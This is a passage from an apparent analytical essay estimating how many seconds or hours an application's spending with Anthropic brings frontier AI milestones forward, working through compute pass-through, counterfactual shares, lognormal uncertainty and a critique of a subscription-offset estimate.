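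Anthropic has since chosen to delay pre-training its next model until at least January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). He wrote that no incident had caused it. Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

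Anthropic's six-week pause could last longer if the company isn't satisfied with its security by January. Amodei expects the smaller research projects that continue during the pause to make up some of the lost time but far from all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). This is some evidence that developers can't easily make up for a delay.

How a pause affects time saved depends on what ends it. Suppose an incident stops all training for 11 days, with or without the application's spending. Developers who were 23 minutes ahead because of that spending are still 23 minutes ahead when they resume. The milestone arrives 11 days late, but 23 minutes sooner than it would have without the application.

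The lead can disappear if the pause ends when security work is finished. Suppose Anthropic will be ready to pre-train its next model on 15 January, whether or not it has 0.0075% more compute. The extra compute can't start the run sooner, but it can shorten a 90-day run by about 10 minutes if the run speeds up in proportion. Experiments run with the extra compute during the pause may also help with later models.

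Extra chips can't speed up the release of a finished model that fails a safety test unless they help developers fix the problem. GPT-6.1 Astra already had its abilities when OpenAI cancelled its release, so the cancellation should affect estimates of when customers can use those abilities, but not estimates of when AI first reached them.

The pauses also slow the company that pauses more than they slow the frontier. OpenAI had resumed training before Anthropic's delay began in November, so at least one of the two was free to train throughout the autumn. A rival that keeps working can reach a milestone first, and spending that speeds up the rival still saves time.

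New laws could stop all frontier developers at once. Amodei has called for a US law that would require developers to assess risks before each new training run and let a regulator block dangerous releases. UA.News also reports that OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. If a law fixed the date of the next step, extra compute wouldn't make it come sooner.

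Power shortages and local opposition to data centres limit the amount of compute. Lowering the pass-through or the new share already accounts for this, so also lowering the time saved would count them twice.

### Adjusting the estimate

Each argument changes the estimate by a factor, and the factor depends on whether the application pays once or keeps paying:

| Argument | Payment in a single year | Bill that grows with the frontier |
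|---|---|---|
| Catching up | No further cut, since the formula already shrinks the saving | Multiply by 1 for next year's model, about 0.7 for 2029 and 0.4 for 2031 |
| AI speeds up research | Keep 48% to 70% of the saving each year instead of 25% | No change |
| Revenue buys more compute | Raises the share kept each year by an unknown amount | Divide by 1 minus the loop strength |
| Something else sets the date | Multiply by the chance that compute sets it | The same |

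The 0.7 for 2029 is a guess between the other two values. The 48% and 70% come from loop strengths of 0.3 and 0.6.

The chance that compute sets the date is also a judgement. For the date when the first developer reaches an ability, 0.8 seems reasonable, with a range of 0.5 to 1. At least one leading developer was free to train throughout the autumn, but safety work delayed both OpenAI and Anthropic within three months, and governments may add their own limits. For one company's next release, the chance should be much lower if that company has said it is waiting for security work.

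In the $6 million example, if the milestone is in 2029 and the revenue loop is 0.2, the time saved is 23 × 0.7 × 0.8 ÷ 0.8, or about 16 minutes. If the milestone is in 2031, it is about 9 minutes. With a revenue loop of zero, these estimates fall to 13 and 7 minutes.

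## The full calculation for three sizes of application

An application that pays Anthropic $100,000 a year is barely among its 11,900 largest customers. One that pays $10 million is in roughly the top 250, and one that pays $1 billion is among the handful that supply a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. The estimates below cover all three sizes, first with generous inputs and then with the values that the evidence supports.

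### A first pass with generous inputs

Suppose Anthropic keeps 66 cents of each dollar after serving costs, partner fees and marketing, its average in the first half of 2026, and spends all 66 cents on new research compute. According to Sacra, Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it spends about $39 billion a year on compute, of which two-thirds, or about $26 billion, goes to research. Compute grows fourfold a year.

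| | $100,000 | $10 million | $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps 66% | $66,000 | $6.6 million | $660 million |
| Share of $26 billion | 0.00025% | 0.025% | 2.5% |
| Time saved for Anthropic | 1 minute | 1.6 hours | 6.6 days |

This estimate takes a few minutes to work out and is nearly always too high. It assumes that no customer would otherwise have paid Anthropic anything, and that Anthropic spends every dollar it keeps on research chips. It also compares the money with research compute in 2026, although most of the chips arrive a year or more later.

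### The inputs

The full calculation requires a milestone and a payment pattern. In the tables below, the milestone is a capability that developers reach in 2029. The application buys directly from Anthropic, and its bill grows as fast as frontier spending. Each input has a central value, with its range in brackets.

| Input | Anthropic alone | Whole frontier | Section that sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
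| Counterfactual share | 0.75 (0.6–0.9) | 0.5 (0.2–0.8) | From the application's bill to what the developer keeps |
| Kept share | 0.7 (0.55–0.85) | The same | From the application's bill to what the developer keeps |
| Pass-through | 0.5 (0.1–1.5) | The same | Whether the developer buys more compute with the money, and when |
| New share | 0.95 (0.9–1) | 0.7 (0.4–0.95) | Whether the extra compute is new or taken from another user |
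| Research share | Two-thirds | Two-thirds | How much compute goes to research and training, and what to divide by |
| Research compute in 2026 | $20 billion (19–22) | $80 billion (60–110) | How much compute goes to research and training, and what to divide by |
| Growth in research spending before the chips run | 3-fold (1.5–5) | The same | How much compute goes to research and training, and what to divide by |
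| Growth rate, g | 1.39 (1.10–1.61) | The same | Converting extra compute into time saved |
| Algorithms | 0.8 (0.55–1) | The same | Converting extra compute into time saved |
| Catching up by 2029 | No cut | 0.7 (0.4–1) | Whether time saved now is still saved years later |
| Chance that compute sets the date | 0.6 (0.3–0.9) | 0.8 (0.5–1) | Whether time saved now is still saved years later |
| Revenue loop | 1.25 (1–1.5) | The same | Whether time saved now is still saved years later |

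The counterfactual share for Anthropic alone is 0.75, on the assumption that half of the spending that would continue without the application would go to a rival.

If spending triples each year, it grows by a factor of 1.5 if the wait before the chips run is four or five months, 3 if it is a year and 5 if it is about a year and a half.

The value of g ranges from threefold to fivefold growth. Anthropic's compute spending tripled to $7.33 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (The Korea Times, 2026). Sacra's figures put spending in the first nine months of 2026 at 4.3 times that of the same period of 2025.

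The chance that compute determines the date is lower for Anthropic alone because no rival can carry on its work while it pauses. The 0.6 figure is a judgement.

We can roughly check the $80 billion another way. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers together probably used less than half. If OpenAI spends $50 billion on compute in 2026 and its share is still in the middle of that range, the five together spend less than $200 billion. If half of that goes to research, they spend less than $100 billion on research, which is consistent with the $80 billion. The check isn't independent, since the $80 billion also relies partly on Epoch AI's chip counts.

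### The result for Anthropic alone

Each row applies one more input to the row above it.

| Step | $100,000 | $10 million | $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 0.75 counterfactual share | $75,000 | $7.5 million | $750 million |
| × 0.7 kept share | $52,500 | $5.25 million | $525 million |
| × 0.5 pass-through | $26,300 | $2.63 million | $263 million |
| × 0.95 new share | $24,900 | $2.49 million | $249 million |
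| × two-thirds research share | $16,600 | $1.66 million | $166 million |
| ÷ $60 billion of research compute | 0.000028% | 0.0028% | 0.28% |
| ÷ 1.39 a year | 6.3 seconds | 10.5 minutes | 17.5 hours |
| × 0.8 algorithms | 5.0 seconds | 8.4 minutes | 14 hours |
| × 0.6 chance that compute sets the date | 3.0 seconds | 5.0 minutes | 8.4 hours |
| × 1.25 revenue loop | 3.8 seconds | 6.3 minutes | 10.5 hours |

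The $10 million application saves Anthropic about six minutes, a fifteenth of the first-pass estimate. The year's wait reduces the estimate most, because it replaces the $26 billion in the first pass with $60 billion, more than twice as much. Pass-through cuts the estimate by another half.

### The result for the whole frontier

| Step | $100,000 | $10 million | $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 0.5 counterfactual share | $50,000 | $5 million | $500 million |
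| × 0.7 kept share | $35,000 | $3.5 million | $350 million |
| × 0.5 pass-through | $17,500 | $1.75 million | $175 million |
| × 0.7 new share | $12,300 | $1.23 million | $123 million |
| × two-thirds research share | $8,200 | $0.82 million | $82 million |
| ÷ $240 billion of research compute | 0.0000034% | 0.00034% | 0.034% |
| ÷ 1.39 a year | 0.77 seconds | 77 seconds | 2.2 hours |
| × 0.8 algorithms | 0.62 seconds | 62 seconds | 1.7 hours |
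| × 0.7 catching up | 0.43 seconds | 43 seconds | 1.2 hours |
| × 0.8 chance that compute sets the date | 0.35 seconds | 35 seconds | 58 minutes |
| × 1.25 revenue loop | 0.43 seconds | 43 seconds | 1.2 hours |

The whole frontier gains about a ninth as much time as Anthropic does, mainly because it has four times as much research compute. So a $10 million application brings the 2029 milestone forward by less than a minute. A thousand such applications, paying $10 billion in total, would bring it forward by about 12 hours, provided that no application's customers had a better substitute among the others.

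The calculation scales the time saved in proportion to spending, but its inputs may differ for larger customers. A customer spending $1 billion supplies 1.2% of Anthropic's revenue at the company's October rate, enough for the people who plan Anthropic's compute purchases to notice. If they respond with a pass-through of 1, the time saved doubles to 21 hours for Anthropic and 2.4 hours for the frontier.

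Spending for only one year has a smaller effect. If the application pays $10 million in 2026 and then closes, the frontier is about 37 seconds ahead at the end of 2027, when the chips have run for a year. By the end of 2029 it is 2 seconds ahead if AI doesn't speed up AI research, and up to 18 seconds ahead if the strength of the research loop is as high as 0.6. There is some reason to expect a stronger loop, because Anthropic warns in its amended prospectus that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration by AI, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

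### Why the mean is higher than the median

Errors in a chain of multiplications are lopsided. Suppose two factors are uncertain, and each is equally likely to be half or double its central value. The four possible products are 0.25, 1, 1 and 4 times the central result. The median is 1, but the mean is 1.56, because the high outcome adds more than the low one takes away. With ten such factors, the median is still 1 and the mean is 9.3.

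To apply this to the real inputs, suppose that each range has an 80% chance of containing the true value, that errors in different inputs are unrelated, and that each input is as likely to be too high by some factor as too low by the same factor. Statisticians call this a lognormal distribution. It has two useful properties:

> σ² of the product = sum of the σ² of the factors, where σ = ln(high ÷ low) ÷ 2.56

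> Mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

For pass-through, ln(1.5 ÷ 0.1) is 2.71, so σ is 1.06 and σ² is 1.12. The frontier inputs together have a σ² of 2.13, so the mean is 2.9 times the median.

| Annual bill | Frontier, median | Frontier, mean | Frontier, 80% range | Anthropic, median | Anthropic, mean | Anthropic, 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.2 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 0.03–1.2 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 5.7 seconds | 0.5–13 seconds |
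| $10 million | 19 seconds | 55 seconds | 3 seconds–2 minutes | 4 minutes | 9.5 minutes | 47 seconds–22 minutes |
| $1 billion | 31 minutes | 1.5 hours | 5 minutes–3.4 hours | 6.8 hours | 16 hours | 1.3–36 hours |

The central estimate for the frontier, 43 seconds, falls between the median and the mean. It is above the median because some inputs have central values above the geometric midpoint of their range. For pass-through, the central value is 0.5 and the geometric midpoint is 0.39.

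About three-quarters of the possible outcomes are below the mean, so the median is a better guide to the likely size of the effect. The mean is better for weighing the harm or benefit of each minute, because a small chance of a large effect counts in proportion to its size.

The total for a thousand applications is as uncertain in percentage terms as the figure for one, because the applications share the same errors. If pass-through is really 1.5, it is 1.5 for all of Anthropic's customers. Errors in different inputs may also be correlated. If compute stays scarce, for example, both pass-through and the new share could be low, which would make the spread wider than the table shows.

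### Which inputs matter most

The next table varies one input at a time for the $10 million application and keeps the others at their central values. With every input at its central value, the estimate is 43 seconds for the whole frontier.

| Input | Time saved at the two ends of its range | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | 9 to 130 seconds | 15 |
| Counterfactual share | 17 to 69 seconds | 4 |
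| Growth before the chips run | 26 to 87 seconds | 3.3 |
| Catching up by 2029 | 25 to 62 seconds | 2.5 |
| New share | 25 to 59 seconds | 2.4 |
| Chance that compute sets the date | 27 to 54 seconds | 2 |
| Research compute in 2026 | 32 to 58 seconds | 1.8 |
| Algorithms | 30 to 54 seconds | 1.8 |
| Kept share | 34 to 53 seconds | 1.5 |
| Revenue loop | 35 to 52 seconds | 1.5 |
| Growth rate | 37 to 55 seconds | 1.5 |

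The answer would be a tenth of a second if every input were at its low end and 52 minutes if every input were at its high end, but both extremes are very unlikely.

Pass-through accounts for about half of the total spread and is the input with the least direct evidence. If we knew it exactly, the mean would be 1.7 times the median instead of 2.9.

The kept share has the best evidence, from Anthropic's accounts, but it is one of the smaller sources of error. Calculating a developer's margin more precisely therefore does little to improve the final estimate. An application's maker can improve it more by asking customers what they would use instead, because the counterfactual share is the second-largest source of error.

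The choice of milestone also matters more than most inputs. If the milestone is a model trained on the first chips the money buys, the catching-up factor is 1 and the saving rises from 43 to 62 seconds. If the milestone is in 2031, the factor is 0.4 and the saving falls to 25 seconds.

### When the estimate turns negative

The tables above treat the cost of serving the application as a cash expense. If Anthropic instead takes the chips from research, it keeps the whole payment, but research immediately loses 15 cents' worth of compute for each dollar paid, and the chips bought with the payment arrive about a year later.

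That delay is a serious problem when a customer's spending is growing. If a bill triples from $3.3 million last year to $10 million this year, this year's requests take $1.5 million of compute from research, but last year's smaller bill paid for the chips that arrive this year. At a pass-through of 0.5, that bill bought $1.67 million of compute. Of this, $1.11 million goes to research, and $0.78 million of that is new to the frontier. Research therefore has a net loss of $0.72 million of compute this year.

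With a counterfactual share of 0.5, the net loss is $0.36 million, compared with $80 billion of frontier research compute this year. That delays the frontier by 1 minute 43 seconds. The frontier table shows a gain of 77 seconds at the same stage of the calculation, before the adjustments for algorithms and later effects. Anthropic alone would lose about six minutes instead of gaining ten and a half.

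In this case the frontier gains only if pass-through is above 0.96, and Anthropic only if it is above 0.71. These thresholds are much higher than the 0.23 for a single payment, because the customer's requests are always a year ahead of the chips it has paid for. If only half the chips come from research and Anthropic rents the rest, the frontier's gain and loss almost exactly cancel at a pass-through of 0.5.

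An application that pays for one year and then closes doesn't have this problem for long, because its requests stop while the chips it helped pay for still arrive. By 2028 the frontier is ahead of where it would otherwise be if pass-through is above about 0.24, given that a dollar buys about a third more compute after a year.

The medians and means above don't account for Anthropic serving growing customers with research chips, so they are too high to the extent that this happens. If it usually happens, the application probably slows the frontier slightly while its bill is growing.

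### The subscription model in hours

*How Much Does It Cost to Offset an LLM Subscription?*, the post that Michael Dickens published in October 2025, estimates the donation that would cancel the harm of a subscription, with a chain similar to the one above. His route has five steps:

1. Each dollar of revenue raises the company's valuation by about $7, a typical multiple for a start-up.
2. The company raises 5% to 20% of its valuation as new capital, which gives $0.35 to $1.40.
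3. It spends that capital.
4. Dividing by the AI companies' total spending in 2026, $66 billion, gives the subscriber's share of the industry.
5. Multiplying by the cost of offsetting the whole industry's harm gives the donation.

For the last step, Dickens assumed that AI safety groups spend $30 million to $100 million a year and that 10 to 100 times as much would be enough. The total cost would then be $300 million to $10 billion.

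The inputs Dickens describes don't obviously lead to his mean of $0.87 and median of $0.06 per dollar of subscription. With $7 of valuation per dollar, the middle of each range gives about $0.02 and the top of each gives $0.21, so a mean of $0.87 requires a wider spread. Some of it probably comes from the valuation, since he notes that investors had paid 36 times revenue for Anthropic, which would raise the top to $1.09. The $66 billion is also uncertain. He listed $63 billion of fundraising by three companies and assumed that it would last 18 months and make up half of the industry's spending, which gives a total of $84 billion a year.

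Later figures have overtaken two of his inputs and weakened a third step.

The spending total is far too low. Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), or $70 billion a year at that rate, which is more than Dickens expected from the whole industry. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Compute for the five leading developers comes to about $160 billion for 2026, excluding salaries and other costs.

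The valuation multiple is too low for Anthropic. Its shares went on sale in November at a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Its annual revenue rate at the end of October was $81 billion (HeadTopics, *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*), so investors paid about $18.50 per dollar of annual revenue. That valuation includes stock options and restricted stock. Without them it is $1.1 trillion, or $13.60 per dollar of revenue.

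The range for new capital fits Anthropic's fundraising well. Anthropic raised 8% of its valuation in February 2026, 7% in May and 7% in November, counting the private sale to companies such as Nvidia and Google alongside the public offering. But these three raises in one year totaled $202 billion, which is 13% of the November valuation and about $2.50 for each dollar of annual revenue.

The step from capital to spending is the weak one. Mowshowitz points out that in October, Anthropic still held nearly all the money it had ever raised. Sacra reports that Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, after using $2 billion in the same months of 2025. When Dickens wrote, investors were paying for much of Anthropic's growth, so it made sense to trace the money through the valuation. Sales now cover more of the cost, and a dollar raised from investors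 may go unspent for some time.

We can convert his middle steps into time saved. At 10% of valuation, $1 of revenue leads to 70 cents of extra spending, so $10 million of revenue leads to $7 million, or 0.011% of $66 billion. Dividing by a growth rate of 1.39 a year gives 40 minutes. A year of a $20 monthly subscription ($240) saves 0.06 seconds.

Updating the two old figures barely changes this, because the higher valuation and the higher spending nearly cancel out. With $1.32 of new capital per dollar, from the November sale alone, and $160 billion of spending, the $10 million saves 31 minutes.

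The estimate for the frontier was 43 seconds, so Dickens's middle steps give a result 56 times as large:

| For $10 million of spending | Dickens's route | The chain above | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra money per dollar | 70 cents of spending of any kind | 8 cents of research compute | 8.6 times |
| Divided by | $66 billion | $240 billion | 3.6 times |
| Time saved before adjustments | 40 minutes | 77 seconds | 31 times |
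| Algorithms, catching up and other adjustments | None | × 0.56 | 1.8 times |
| Time saved | 40 minutes | 43 seconds | 56 times |

Most of the gap comes from deductions between the customer's payment and the new chips. Dickens counts the whole subscription as new revenue, all the capital as spent and all the spending as an addition to the industry. The calculation above subtracts half of the bill to account for customers who would have paid anyway, half of what Anthropic keeps because Anthropic would save it, and nearly a third of the resulting compute because rivals would have used it.

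The gap also lowers the donations. If we keep his last step and divide by 56, the median falls from 6 cents to 0.1 cents per dollar, and the mean from 87 cents to 1.6 cents. For a $240-a-year subscription, that is 26 cents a year at the median or $3.75 at the mean. The subscription figures are rougher than those for applications, because Anthropic doesn't publish what a subscriber costs to serve, and a heavy user may cost more than the monthly fee.

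His mean is 14.5 times his median, compared with 2.9 times for time saved. The cost of offsetting the industry's harm has the widest range in his model, with the top 33 times the bottom, and an estimate in hours doesn't need it. If his results follow a lognormal distribution, about seven-eighths of the outcomes are below the mean. The 87 cents is the right figure for expected harm, but the figure for any particular subscription is probably lower.

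### Checking someone else's estimate

1. **Whose progress, and which milestone?** A figure for one developer can be nine times the figure for the whole frontier.
2. **Does it start from payments to frontier developers?** An application's sales are the wrong starting point, and a run rate can be more than twice the past year's payments.
3. **Do the inputs come from the same period?** Epoch AI gives Anthropic a gross margin of 40% for 2025, from press reports. By the first half of 2026 it kept 85 cents of each dollar after serving costs.
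4. **What would the customers have done otherwise?** An estimate that leaves this out assumes that they would have stopped using frontier models altogether.
5. **Why would the developer spend the money on chips?** If an estimate gives no pass-through, it usually assumes 1. Ask what happens at 0.1.
6. **Where do the chips come from?** Chips taken from a rival help the buyer but not the frontier. Chips taken from the developer's own research can turn the gain into a loss.
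7. **What does it divide by?** The divisor should be research compute in the year when the new chips run. Dividing by the cost of final training runs makes the result about ten times too large, and dividing by last year's research compute can make it three times too large.
8. **Does the spending continue?** One year's payment loses most of its effect within a few years. A bill that keeps pace with the frontier keeps a steady lead, and adding up the lead for each year counts it several times.
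9. **Is the result a median or a mean?** If there is only one number and no range, try halving and doubling the pass-through and the counterfactual share together. The answer will move by a factor of 16 between the two ends.
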